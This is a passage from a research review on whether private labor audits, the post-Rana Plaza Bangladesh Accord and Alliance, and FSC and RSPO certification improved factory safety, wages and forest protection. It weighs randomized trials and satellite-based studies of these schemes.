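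These effects are real but fairly small. They multiply in the researchers' model, so an all-male team paid by the supplier and including a returning auditor would record about 17% fewer violations than a mixed-gender team of newcomers paid by the buyer. That difference cannot account for the gap between ELEVATE's audits and its surveys, or for an industry of multi-story factories without proper fire exits. The larger failures probably come from features of nearly all standard audits, such as short visits, on-site interviews and checklists.

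The 8% may also understate the effect of money, because the study compared two kinds of paying client, and the buyers were not neutral either. A brand that has already placed an order may prefer not to hear about a hazard such as a locked door. Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* (2015), a summary of research on financial, regulatory and factory auditors, identifies two more pressures toward leniency: competition from other auditors and the chance to sell the inspected company other services.

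### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when neither the inspected company nor its customers choose or pay the auditor. The audits covered pollution, not labor. The law required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors often charged less than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that they sometimes didn't take them.

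Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truthtelling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, while true emissions were typically higher. For two years the researchers ran a randomized trial on 473 plants in two heavily polluted regions. Half of the plants in each region, chosen at random, went on hiring their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

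- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee high enough to cover the work.
- Independent staff went back to some plants and took the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal standard. In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings.

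This is the strongest evidence that conflicts of interest cause bad audits and that removing them can change what the inspected companies do. It does not show which of the four changes mattered most, since every plant in the treatment group received all four. The results also may not carry over fully to labor conditions, because it is harder for a second team to check whether a supervisor harasses women on the night shift than to repeat a chimney reading. The plants also had a regulator to fear, whereas a clothing factory that fails a voluntary audit faces only its customers, who may not want to act.

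### The case for audits

Defenders of private inspection argue that it fills a gap left by weak governments. Even Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights* reports that private auditors are more likely than government inspectors to visit garment and electronics factories in countries from Vietnam to Honduras. An auditor who can't find forced labor can still notice a missing fire extinguisher, an unmarked aisle or a filthy toilet, and these problems matter to workers.

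Some of the data support this modest claim. At the firm that Short and colleagues studied, a factory's second audit recorded about 0.9 fewer violations than its first, and its fourth about 2.8 fewer. That is a large decline from an average of 6.5, and it held after the researchers accounted for the narrower scope of follow-up audits. Factories may well have been fixing the listed violations, but they may also have been learning what auditors look for and hiding it better, and the data cannot distinguish between the two. The decline is compatible with the flat average in the Cornell records, because individual factories can improve while buyers add new ones that start with poor compliance.

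Whether factories improve may depend on what the buyer does with audit findings. Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2019) matched the audits of one clothing and equipment retailer, known for taking labor conditions seriously, with its purchase orders. The retailer persuaded factories to improve and dropped some that performed badly. But factories that raised their standards did not get more orders, and those whose standards slipped tended, if anything, to get more. A factory owner who noticed this would do just enough to avoid being dropped. According to Harvard Business School's *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling*, a study of Chinese factories found that buyers' audit scores were not associated with better compliance on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security.

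So the defense of audits holds for visible faults that are cheap to fix, at factories whose buyers follow up. It is weakest where the potential harm is greatest. The certificate at Ali Enterprises gave no protection against locked exits, even though they are among the simplest and most visible hazards.

### Audits as legal evidence

Several governments now require, or plan to require, that companies look for human rights abuses in their supply chains and deal with them, a process known as due diligence. Companies that already pay for audits will want to offer them as proof of due diligence. In *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers*, written for the campaign group Partners for Dignity and Rights, Canning (2025) warns that such laws, including the European Union's due diligence directive, may entrench social auditing despite its poor record.

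Canning's main evidence is three disputes over unpaid wages and severance at garment factories in Thailand and Cambodia during the pandemic. In two of them, the private firms ELEVATE and Impactt and the Fair Labor Association, a multistakeholder initiative, maintained that low-paid workers had freely given up money they were owed. Thai labor authorities had upheld the workers' complaints in one of those two disputes, at the Hong Seng Knitting factory. In the third dispute, at V.K. Garment in Thailand, Canning says that the auditing firm Intertek wrote three different versions of one audit. This came out because workers sued, and the case was still before British judges in June 2025. Canning chose these cases to make an argument, but outsiders seldom see audit files, so court cases are among the few places where such conduct could come to light.

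In December 2020, American officials at the port of Newark stopped two shipments of clothes that North Korean workers had made in the Chinese city of Dandong. The manufacturer submitted two social audits as evidence that there was no forced labor at the plant. The Outlaw Ocean's *Can Social Audits Work in China?* reports that an administrative law judge rejected the claim because the auditors had probably made no effort to distinguish the workers' nationalities. Nova argues that auditing is pointless in Xinjiang, where the Chinese state runs forced labor programs for Uyghurs. Workers there cannot safely tell an auditor that they are working against their will.

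Human Rights Watch wants lawmakers to reject any "safe harbor" rule that would shield a company from penalties because it had commissioned an audit. Such a rule would give buyers a new reason to want clean reports, while auditors would still have little to lose by supplying them. Financial auditors can face civil or criminal liability for negligence, but Canning notes that no clear precedent yet exists for holding social auditors liable. Pollution audits in Gujarat were already compulsory when Duflo and colleagues began their study, but they were mostly unreliable until someone other than the plant chose and paid the auditor and checked the readings.

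## What changed in Bangladesh's factories after Rana Plaza?

Before 2013, most large clothing buyers in Bangladesh audited their suppliers separately. Within months of the Rana Plaza collapse, buyers had formed two joint programs that inspected buildings and cut off factories that refused to make repairs. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a contract between brands and unions. A group of mostly North American companies ran the other program, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, themselves. Because the two programs worked in the same industry at the same time, they allow a rough comparison between an enforceable agreement and a looser commitment.

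### The Accord and the Alliance

Forty brands and retailers initially signed the Accord, along with two global unions and eight Bangladeshi ones. By July 2015, the Accord had 220 company signatories, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020) describes a steering committee of three brand representatives, three union representatives and a neutral chair appointed by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labor agency.

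Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* lists several duties the brands took on: independent inspections, publication of every inspection report and repair plan, and making sure that factories had enough money for repairs. They also had to stop buying from any factory that refused to operate safely. The unions used the agreement's arbitration clause against two global brands in 2016, and both cases ended in settlements, according to the Financial Times' *Rana Plaza five years on* (2018).

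According to *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024), several American retailers refused to sign the Accord because unions were parties to it and its arbitration was legally binding. They formed the Alliance instead. Its 29 members, including Walmart, Gap and Target, accounted for most North American garment imports from Bangladesh and bought from 600 to 700 factories employing 1.21 million workers. Their five-year agreement had more limited binding commitments than the Accord, including on paying for repairs.

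That difference mattered less in practice than on paper. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) reports that both programs provided some financing help, but factories paid for most of the repairs themselves while buyers pressed them to lower their prices. Some factories raised workers' production targets to cover the cost, and others closed.

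Factories also faced much the same threat under either program, but the Accord added a way to punish buyers. The Alliance suspended 179 factories for failing to comply with its requirements, and each lost the business of all 29 members at once. The economist Benjamin Powell, writing for the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, counts 156 factory closures that followed violations of the Accord's standards.

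### Counting repairs

The Accord's inspectors found far more violations than earlier auditors had. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) reports that by 2018 they had identified 131,953 high-risk fire, structural and electrical violations at 1,621 factories and verified that 97,235 had been corrected. That is an average of 81 violations per factory, about 60 of them fixed. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories* gives a later total of more than 140,000 and says that factories have eliminated most of them. According to *Rana Plaza six years on* (2019), the Alliance claimed in its final report that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs and that it had trained close to 1.6 million workers in fire safety.

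These repairs were real changes to buildings. In 2017 focus groups that Bossavie and colleagues cite, workers described wider exit stairs, and one said he could now speak up if he saw a crack in a wall. But the counts do not show how much of the repair work was due to either program. The government and the ILO began their own safety program after the disaster, and some factories would have made repairs to keep nervous customers even if nobody had signed an agreement. Completion rates can also rise because the worst factories close or are removed from the program. The 74% and 93% are not comparable, since each program kept its own list of hazards and did its own verification.

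Still, the case for a large effect is stronger here than in most before-and-after comparisons. Factories had gone through years of social audits without installing proper fire exits, so no earlier trend would explain tens of thousands of repairs in five years. It is harder to tell how much of the change the Accord caused and how much came from everything else that followed the disaster.

The number of lives saved is less certain. The Worker Rights Consortium, which helped oversee the Accord as a witness signatory, says the program prevented hundreds and probably thousands of deaths. It also says fires and collapses killed nearly 2,000 Bangladeshi garment workers between 2005 and 2013. More than half of them died at Rana Plaza. Because one building accounts for so much of the toll, several years without another such disaster could partly be luck, even if the repairs greatly reduced the risk.

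### A trial of safety committees

Boudreau's study is the strongest evidence on what buyers can make factories do. In July 2013 Bangladesh amended its labor law to require a safety committee, with equal numbers of workers and managers, in every factory with at least 50 workers. Factory owners feared the committees would lead to collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to issue the rules and then did little to enforce them.

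The Alliance decided to enforce this law on its suppliers in stages, and Boudreau chose by lottery which factories went first. The trial covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers in 2017 and 2018. In the 41 factories that went first, the Alliance trained committee members for two days, approved a plan of activities and monitored it closely for six months. Factories that repeatedly failed to send in evidence moved closer to suspension. The other 43 joined the program after the study ended. Four factories dropped out, three because the Alliance suspended them for slow building repairs, leaving 80 for the analysis.

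Nearly all the factories had a committee on paper when the trial began, but only 15% of the committees had ever assessed the factory's risks. About five months later, 56% of committees in the first group had done so, compared with 15% in the other. The first group's committees also met about 54% more often. The first group gained 0.22 standard deviations relative to the other on an index of compliance with the law.

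Safety also improved, but by less. Workers were 9% to 18% more likely to use machine guards and wear the right protective equipment. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, about 15% fewer workers visited the clinic each day, though this result is only suggestive. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, probably because workers and committees reported more of the minor ones. The committees did not speed up building repairs, which cost much more than protective equipment.

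Boudreau found no sign that these gains reduced pay, jobs or output. Estimated productivity was 4% to 6% higher in the first group after she excluded a factory that had partly shut down. That increase could be due to chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than about 3.4%. Workers' job satisfaction did drop at first.

The averages combine factories with very different results. Boudreau grouped the factories by how often managers held production meetings with workers, a rough measure of management quality. The table shows the effects at about five months, in standard deviations.

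| Outcome | All factories | Weaker management | Stronger management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.22 | +0.08 | +0.36 |
| Safety index | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.23 |
| Job satisfaction and well-being | −0.15 | −0.27 | −0.03 |

Only the gap in compliance is clearly larger than chance would produce, but the pattern suggests that pressure from buyers works best on factories that are already able to respond. In badly run factories, workers may have seen managers set up a committee and then ignore it, though Boudreau had no data to confirm this.

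A few months after the close monitoring ended, the gain in compliance was as large as before, but the gain in safety had shrunk to 0.08 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The drop in job satisfaction had disappeared.

The trial also gives a reason to be careful with the Alliance's own statistics. Boudreau's team found that in 13 of the 36 factories that had taken part by the second visit, the committee had not carried out a risk assessment, although the Alliance's records showed that it had. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the document. Repairs such as fire doors are harder to fake than documents, so the 93% repair rate may be more accurate, but that figure also comes from the Alliance.

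Both groups in the trial already faced the Alliance's building inspections and its threat of suspension, so the results measure the effect of enforcing one more rule, not the effect of the Alliance as a whole. The trial did not test the Accord.

### Pay and conditions across the industry

Bossavie and colleagues used six rounds of Bangladesh's national labor survey, from 2003 to 2016, to study what happened to garment workers generally. In the version they published in 2023, they compared the change for garment workers with the change for other workers, first in the districts that contain most export factories and then in the rest of the country. The estimated effect is the difference between those two differences. This extension of difference-in-differences removes the influence of anything that affected all workers in the export districts, such as a boom in Dhaka, or garment workers everywhere.

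Relative to other workers, garment workers' conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations after Rana Plaza, and their wages rose by about 10%. If conditions followed a bell curve, the improvement in conditions would move a typical worker from the middle of the old distribution to roughly the 79th percentile. The index of conditions in Nagashima (2024), *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector*, combines sick leave, maternity leave, written contracts, work-related injuries and illness, hazards and harassment. It is a poor measure of whether a building would survive a fire. Nagashima also notes that garment and other workers had followed similar trends before the collapse, which supports the comparison.

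Two earlier working papers from the same project were less favorable. The 2019 version, by Bossavie and colleagues, found that fewer workers had written contracts and that women's hourly wages had fallen significantly after a few years. The 2020 version compared garment workers with a weighted mix of other industries that had followed similar trends. It found that working conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Women's wages were 20% higher than in the comparison group in 2013, no different in 2015 and 20% to 25% lower in 2016. By 2016 women were also 19 percentage points less likely to have a written contract, though the researchers call the evidence on contracts suggestive.

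The main change between the 2020 and 2023 versions is the comparison group. If women's garment wages fell throughout the country after 2013, the 2020 method would count the fall as an effect of the reforms, while the 2023 method would largely cancel it out. The right choice of method depends on whether the reforms also reached garment workers outside the export districts. The published result deserves more weight because it also controls for local shocks. But a wage estimate that changes sign with the comparison group is fragile, whereas the improvement in conditions appears in every version.

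The 10% also cannot be attributed to the Accord or the Alliance, which dealt with safety rather than pay. After workers protested, the government raised the minimum monthly wage for the lowest grade of garment worker by 77%, from 3,000 to 5,300 taka, at the end of 2013. The study estimates the combined effect of that increase, the inspections and buyers' growing reluctance to use small subcontractors.

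### Did the reforms cost jobs?

Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023) argue in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* that the reforms did serious damage. Using synthetic control with other countries as the comparison, they estimate that the reaction to the disaster left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment jobs by 2017 than it would otherwise have had.

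As Powell makes clear, these are losses relative to expected growth, not an absolute fall. The industry employed about 4 million people in 2013. If it still employed about that many in 2017, the estimate implies that it would otherwise have employed about 5.6 million, which requires growth of roughly 9% a year. The industry had grown by an average of 15.5% a year since the early 1980s, so 9% isn't absurd, but much of that earlier growth came when the industry was small, and growth had to slow at some point.

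Spillovers to the comparison countries may also have inflated the estimate. IEA's *Bangladesh’s garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*, a sympathetic account of the study from another free-market think tank, says that the study compared Bangladesh with its near neighbors and that buyers moved orders to other countries. If some of those orders went to the comparison countries, the estimate counts them twice. For example, if Bangladesh and its synthetic counterpart would each have had 5 million jobs, and 500,000 moved from Bangladesh to the counterpart, the gap between them would be 1 million jobs, double the true loss.

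Bangladesh's minimum wage also rose sharply in the same period, and Western governments withdrew trade benefits. The disaster itself may have driven some buyers away, and more might have left without a credible safety program. The study's estimate covers the whole reaction to Rana Plaza, so we cannot tell from it what would have happened after the collapse without the Accord and the Alliance.

Even if no factory appears on both lists, the two programs' 335 closures and suspensions amount to less than 7% of the country's 5,000 or more garment factories. Most of a one-third shortfall in factory numbers must therefore have had other causes, such as higher costs or fewer orders for subcontractors. Bossavie and colleagues (2020) note that the number of factories registered with the main trade association fell noticeably after the collapse, but total garment employment did not. They take this as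 a sign that work moved from small factories to larger ones, which may have been an improvement for workers in crowded, converted buildings.

The reforms probably slowed the industry's growth somewhat, since factories had to pay for expensive repairs without receiving higher prices. Boudreau's finding of no job losses is consistent with this, because safety committees are cheap. But the 28% figure looks more like an upper estimate of the effect of everything that followed Rana Plaza than a measure of the effect of the safety programs.

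### What became of the two programs

The Alliance closed on schedule at the end of 2018. Twenty-two of its 29 members joined a successor called Nirapon, which was still operating in mid-2023.

In December 2018 a court case left the Accord's future in Bangladesh in doubt, and by January 2019 it had handed 100 factories over to the government's inspectorate. By then, more than 190 brands had signed a second, three-year agreement. In June 2020 a new Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the Accord's local staff, inspections and complaints procedure. Brands, unions and factory owners each hold six of the 18 seats on its board. Owners had no seats on the Accord's steering committee, so the change gave them a third of the votes in the body that inspects their factories.

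The brands' legal duties remained in a separate contract with the unions. They renewed it as the International Accord in 2021, announced in December 2022 that it would extend to Pakistan, and renewed it again in 2023. The number of signatories reached a record 300 in September 2026 (Lawler, 2026, *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord*). But the Accord's public register of each factory's progress has included one factory with 3,720 workers that was behind schedule and had finished only 52% of its repairs.

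The state has also become more active. Its inspectorate stopped production at three garment factories in July 2026 because of concerns about their buildings (Singsit, *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns*, 2026). In *Bangladesh Labour Rights* (2026), IndustriALL, one of the global unions behind the Accord, welcomes new laws on worker safety, maternity leave and social security. In November a government-appointed board raised the minimum wage by 36%, to 17,000 taka ($136) a month, less than workers had demanded (Singsit, *Bangladesh hikes garment minimum wage by 36%, falling short of demands*, 2026).

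### Why factories complied

Unlike in the earlier audit programs, members of the new programs acted together and were willing to stop buying from a factory. Companies joined both kinds of program voluntarily, so voluntary entry by itself explains little of the change.

There is good evidence that this kind of leverage works. In Boudreau's trial, factories had ignored a legal duty until their customers enforced it. She also cites Amengual and Distelhorst's study of Gap's suppliers, in which a failing audit grade improved compliance if it came with a threat of fewer orders. Even under close monitoring, though, many committees did not do what the law required, and buyers cannot threaten subcontractors they don't know about. The Financial Times reported in 2018 that secret subcontracting was still thought to be a problem.

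The law set the standard that the Alliance enforced in the trial, and the higher legal minimum wage probably accounts for much of any rise in pay. But the law did little to make factories safer without the buyers, at least in the early years.

The effect of the Accord's binding terms is harder to determine. Anner argues that they were decisive because they gave workers' representatives real power and held brands responsible for the effects of their purchasing. But the Alliance also reported a high rate of repairs, without giving unions a way to enforce its members' promises. Its members may have been trying to match the stricter Accord, however, and public attention was intense throughout the Alliance's five years. Binding terms should matter most after that attention fades, when a brand might otherwise quietly drop its commitments. The Accord's survival is consistent with this but does not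 prove it, because signing again was voluntary each time the contract expired.

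## Has certification of timber and palm oil reduced deforestation?

Forest certification relies mainly on a reward, whereas buyers got Bangladesh's factories to make repairs by threatening to take their orders elsewhere. A producer that passes an audit may sell its timber or palm oil under a label, and customers who care about forests are supposed to pay more for it or choose it over competing products. The FSC runs such a label for timber. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), founded in 2004, certifies about a fifth of the world's palm oil.

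Researchers have used satellite images to test whether certified land lost less forest than it would have without certification. For timber, their estimates range from no effect to a fairly large one, though some of the large effects are hard to attribute to certification alone. For palm oil, the main study found that certification cut the rate of forest loss by a third, but on land that had very little forest left.

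### What the two labels require

A logging company that wants an FSC certificate must follow ten principles, which cover workers' rights as well as forest care. According to *Do forest-management plans and FSC certification help avoid deforestation* (Tritsch, Le Velly and colleagues, 2020), an independent body inspects the company's concession, the area it has a permit to log, before issuing a certificate. The certificate lasts five years, and auditors return every year to check that the company still complies.

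The FSC allows certified companies to log. They must protect forest of high conservation value, meaning areas especially important for wildlife, water or local communities. Elsewhere they may fell trees if they limit the damage to those they leave, so a forest can lose trees every year and remain certified.

An oil palm plantation replaces the forest, so the RSPO's forest rules mainly govern which land a grower may clear. *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2017) describes the rules that applied until 2018. For plantings since November 2005, growers could not clear primary forest or areas of high conservation value. They also had to keep the vegetation along rivers, avoid steep slopes, get the consent of local communities and stop using fire. But they could clear forest that loggers had already thinned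 or degraded, and they could plant up to 100 hectares on peat. Carlson and colleagues attribute this leniency to the fact that companies and civil society groups had to compromise when they negotiated the standard in 2013.

Outside auditors check RSPO growers too, and campaign groups have questioned the auditors' credibility. Researchers can use satellite images to measure how much forest a certified plantation lost, but they usually cannot tell whether the loss broke the rules, because growers do not have to publish the boundaries of the areas they promise to protect.

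### Ten certified logging areas

Researchers often cannot average over large groups of FSC-certified logging companies in the tropics because there are so few. Rana and Sills (2017), in *Does certification change the trajectory of tree cover in working forests*, instead used synthetic control, comparing tree loss up to 2012 in each of ten certified logging areas with that in a weighted mix of uncertified areas. Three of the certified areas were in the Brazilian Amazon, three in Gabon and four in Indonesian Borneo.

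Most of the estimates favor certification, but few are distinguishable from chance. Rana and Sills ran placebo tests, in which they pretended that each uncertified area had been certified and calculated the "effect." They counted an estimate for a certified area as significant if it fell outside the middle 80% of these placebo effects. That standard is lenient, since about one in five estimates would meet it even if certification did nothing. For two of the Indonesian areas, they made 13 yearly estimates. Two of these estimates met the standard, which is no more than chance would produce, and one of those two was an increase in tree loss.

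In the published version, *Does Certification Change the Trajectory of Tree Cover in Working Forests* (2018), Rana and Sills kept only one area per country, where the synthetic control matched the earlier record well. Certification had no significant effect in the Gabonese area in any year. The Brazilian area lost less tree cover than its synthetic control in the first year after certification, more in each of the next four years, and less again in 2010 and 2012. The Indonesian area lost less than its synthetic control in both years with data. In 2012 it lost 0.18% of its tree cover, compared with an estimated 0.32% without certification, a difference of at most about 240 hectares in a concession of 171,340 hectares.

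Part of the difficulty is that satellite data don't distinguish between trees a company harvested and land a farmer cleared for good. In Brazil, Rana and Sills tried to separate the two by the size of the gaps in the forest. Small gaps, which are more likely to come from logging, became less common in every year after certification, as one would expect if companies adopted the careful felling the FSC requires. Certification had no consistent effect on large gaps, which are more often new farmland.

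An earlier study of Indonesian Borneo had more favorable results. In *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) used village-level data to compare certified with uncertified logging concessions. They estimate that FSC certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008 and the incidence of air pollution by 31%, but increased forest perforation, the opening of small holes inside the forest, by 4 square kilometers on average.

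Three of the four Indonesian areas that Rana and Sills studied were certified by 2008. Using synthetic controls, they found no consistent benefit in any of the three. Those controls matched the earlier record less well than the control for the fourth area did, so the results don't refute the more favorable estimate. With so few certified concessions, the answer can easily depend on the method.

### Certificates and compulsory plans in the Congo Basin

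Tritsch and colleagues studied many more concessions. Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Gabon and the Republic of Congo all require logging companies to have a government-approved management plan. The plan divides a concession into blocks that the company logs in turn, usually over 25 to 30 years, and sets aside land for conservation and for villages. Companies are supposed to prepare a plan within three years of getting a concession, but approval took nine years on average, and only 5% of concessions had an approved plan within three. Because of these delays, the researchers could match concessions that had plans with similar ones that did not have them yet.

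Concessions with plans approved between 2000 and 2005 lost 74% less forest from 2000 to 2010 than matched concessions, or 681 hectares less per concession. Those with plans approved later showed no detectable difference. FSC-certified concessions lost 48% less forest than similar concessions without a plan.

The 48% reduction may not be due to FSC certification, because all 25 certified concessions also had an approved plan. Tritsch and colleagues found no significant difference between these concessions and those that had a plan but no certificate. The reduction may have come from the plans, which the law required, or from whatever led some companies to prepare theirs early.

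This comparison is not precise enough to show that FSC certification had no added effect. No certificate was more than five years old, and the researchers urge caution about this part of the analysis. Governments in the region often fail to enforce the plans they approve, so annual FSC audits could plausibly make companies carry out plans they would otherwise ignore. The 74% is also less certain than it looks, because the advantage of the early plans was no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured the change in forest loss since the 1990s instead of the level.

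The plans' benefit was concentrated near villages, main roads and previously cleared land. Near previously cleared land, a patch of forest was 69% less likely to disappear if the concession had an early plan. Farther away, there was no significant difference. The plans may work by requiring companies to control access to the roads that loggers open and that farmers, hunters and illegal loggers then use.

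### What the reviews of timber certification conclude

The Green Climate Fund's reviewers found only five certification studies with strong causal evidence, and those studies had conflicting results. *Effectiveness and Economic Viability of Forest Certification* (2022), a systematic review from Germany's Thünen Institute of Forestry, had looser standards and also covered wealthy countries, but it found only 11 empirical studies of deforestation. Six reported a benefit and five reported no difference.

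Such a tally gives every study equal weight. The review reports a 48% difference between certified and uncertified concessions in the Congo Basin but doesn't mention that the difference disappears when the uncertified concessions also have a plan. Only one of the 11 studies checked whether clearing had moved outside the certified land. Tritsch and colleagues cite another review, from 2018, which concluded that the evidence increasingly pointed to no effect on forest cover, except in Chile.

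The Thünen review calls most of the benefits minor because they amount to less than 1% of the forest. That can be misleading, since many of these forests were losing little to begin with. In Chile, certified properties converted 1.15% of their natural forest a year, compared with 2.06% in the control group. This is a difference of only 0.91 percentage points, but a reduction of 44%. Gabon as a whole lost just 0.22% of its forest between 2000 and 2010, so no scheme could have saved much forest there.

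### How certification affected palm oil plantations

Indonesian palm oil plantations were losing forest far faster than that. Carlson and colleagues mapped 2,331 of them, covering about 188,000 square kilometers. By January 2017, 163 of them were certified or had announced plans to seek certification. The researchers used satellite data to track forest loss and fires in each plantation every year from 2001 to 2015. They counted land as forest only if trees covered more than 90% of it in 2000, and they excluded tree plantations, which can look like natural forest from above.

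A direct comparison would have been misleading, because the plantations that sought certification were very different from the rest.

| | Certified plantations | Uncertified plantations |
|---|---|---|
| Land under forest in 2000 | 12% | 36% |
| Land under oil palm in 2000 | 40% | 6.5% |
| Share of the 2000 forest lost by 2015 | 84% | 38% |

About 97% of the forest that certified growers lost disappeared before they began the certification process, so holding a certificate cannot explain most of the gap that makes them look much worse than other growers in these figures.

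To account for the differences, the researchers first estimated how likely each plantation was to seek certification, based on its characteristics, including its rates of forest loss up to 2008, just before the first Indonesian certificate. They matched each certified plantation with uncertified ones on the same island that had a similar likelihood. Then they used a version of difference-in-differences to compare how forest loss changed in the two groups once certification began.

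The researchers estimate that certification slowed forest loss on the certified plantations by 33%, which was far from enough to stop it. After certification began, the plantations lost an average of 6.6% of their remaining forest a year, and the researchers estimate they would have lost 9.8% without it. At these rates, a forest shrinks to half its size in about ten years with certification, compared with just under seven without it.

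The result held in most of the researchers' alternative models, including one that matched plantations belonging to the same company. It did not hold when they lowered the threshold for counting land as forest from 90% tree cover to 60% or 30%. This is consistent with the certification rules, under which auditors were less likely to treat thinner forest as worth protecting. The effect was limited to Indonesian Borneo, where certification reduced deforestation by 40%. On Sumatra, certified plantations had so little forest left that the satellite data may have been too coarse to detect a change.

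Companies may also have cleared land early because they knew certification would restrict them later. Matching plantations on their forest loss up to 2008 could hide this, because it pairs certified plantations with uncertified ones that were also clearing quickly. So Carlson and colleagues repeated the analysis with matches based on the years up to 2003, before the RSPO existed. In this analysis, plantations that were later certified cleared 36% more than their matches from eight to four years before certification. Afterward they cleared 20% less, a difference that could be due to chance.

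If the early clearing was a response to the RSPO, the 33% figure overstates how much forest the scheme saved, and the scheme may even have caused a net loss. But heavy clearing a few years before certification may simply be how plantations develop. A grower cannot get a certificate until it has a working mill, and it needs to plant a lot of land to keep a mill supplied.

### Why a one-third cut saved so little forest

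Carlson and colleagues estimate that certification saved 21 square kilometers of forest in Indonesia through 2015. The country's oil palm plantations had lost more than 23,000 square kilometers since 2000. Certification saved so little mainly because certified plantations had little forest left. In 2015 they contained 330 square kilometers, or 0.86% of the 38,286 that remained in all Indonesian oil palm plantations.

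Plantations across the country were then losing forest at 4.0% a year. Cutting that rate by a third across all the remaining forest would have saved about 500 square kilometers in one year. But the growers with the most forest have the most to give up by joining, so it is far from certain that certification would have had the same effect on them.

Several features of the system led growers to certify land they had already cleared. Certification required a working mill, so certified estates were mostly planted already. Companies also tended to start with their oldest plantations, and they certified less than one a year on average. By March 2017, no plantation first developed after 2008 had a certificate. This part of the bias should shrink as members certify the rest of their land.

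Other causes may last longer. Indonesian law requires companies to use all the arable land they lease, including forest, so a grower that protects a large forest risks breaking the law. Avoiding forested land, or having the forest removed from the lease, is simpler. The grower can then meet the RSPO's standard without protecting any forest, and someone else may clear the land. Auditing and managing a plantation with a lot of forest also costs more, and growers earn little extra for it.

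Timber certification has a similar bias. According to the Thünen review, it was supposed to spread mainly in tropical countries but has grown mostly in the temperate forests of Europe and North America. Subtropical Asia and Latin America, where forest loss is among the fastest, account for only about 4% of the area that the FSC and its main competitor have certified.

### Peat and fire

Draining and burning peat releases large amounts of carbon, and smoke from Indonesia's fires is a serious health hazard. Carlson and colleagues found no evidence that certification slowed the clearing of forest on peat. Few of the plantations had such forest, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. But the standard allowed some planting on peat at the time, so there was less reason to expect a benefit.

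After checking earlier trends, the researchers rejected the claim that certification had reduced fires. Certified plantations had clearly fewer fires than others after 2009, and in the main model, certification accounted for some of the difference. But the gap had opened several years before certification began. Miteva and colleagues found no significant effect of the FSC on fires in Borneo either.

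### Did the clearing move elsewhere?

Farmers can sell palm fruit to a certified mill without being certified themselves, so the RSPO could affect forests far outside its members' plantations. Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020), in *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*, looked for such effects in Indonesian Borneo. They laid a grid of points over all the land close enough to supply a palm oil mill. For each forested point, they calculated the share of nearby milling capacity that was certified each year, then tested whether the forest was more or less likely to disappear as that share rose.

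The effect depended on how the government had zoned the land. In the official forest estate, where growing oil palm is mostly illegal, spillovers from certification saved about 49 square kilometers of forest by 2016. On land zoned for farming and other uses, which also contains a lot of natural forest, they caused the loss of about 46 square kilometers, so the net effect was indistinguishable from zero.

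Heilmayr and colleagues think the mills' purchasing rules explain this pattern. Certified mills were supposed to buy from legal sources and may have started asking farmers to prove that their fruit came from outside the forest estate. Some farmers who would have cleared land illegally may then have cleared land legally elsewhere. If so, the RSPO helped the government enforce its zoning, which has some value, but did not reduce total clearing.

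The study confirms a small benefit inside certified plantations. It estimates that certification directly saved 28 square kilometers of forest in Indonesian Borneo, and the estimated effect hardly changed when the researchers allowed for spillovers. Palm oil concessions there lost 14,432 square kilometers of forest over the same period. Even the highest estimate of the forest the RSPO saved, directly and indirectly, is less than 2% of that loss.

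### The 2018 rules and later evidence

In late 2018 the RSPO tightened its standard. Growers must now also identify and conserve areas with high carbon stock, which closes much of the gap that had let them clear logged forest. Certified mills must also make sure the fruit they buy from outside suppliers is legal. The satellite data in the studies by Carlson and Heilmayr and their colleagues end in 2015 and 2016, so their results apply only to the older, weaker rules.

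The best evidence from the years after the change is about pledges by individual companies, which lack the RSPO's shared rules and certificates. By 2020, companies with 83% of the palm oil refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia had pledged not to produce or buy palm oil from newly cleared land. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia’s palm oil sector achieve high compliance* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) traced which plantations supplied mills whose owners had made such a pledge.

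Plantations whose mill owners made pledges lost an average of 7.10% of their forest a year before 2013 and 0.48% a year from 2018 to 2020, so the companies largely kept their pledges. But forest loss fell almost as much on plantations whose mill owners made no pledge, from 7.12% to 0.62%, so the pledges had no detectable effect.

Stigler and colleagues offer several reasons why clearing fell everywhere. By 2012 forest covered only about a tenth of the land in either group of plantations. Palm oil prices were low from 2018 to 2020, which made new planting less profitable. The government had also restricted new plantations and the clearing of peat, although critics doubt that it enforced those rules well.

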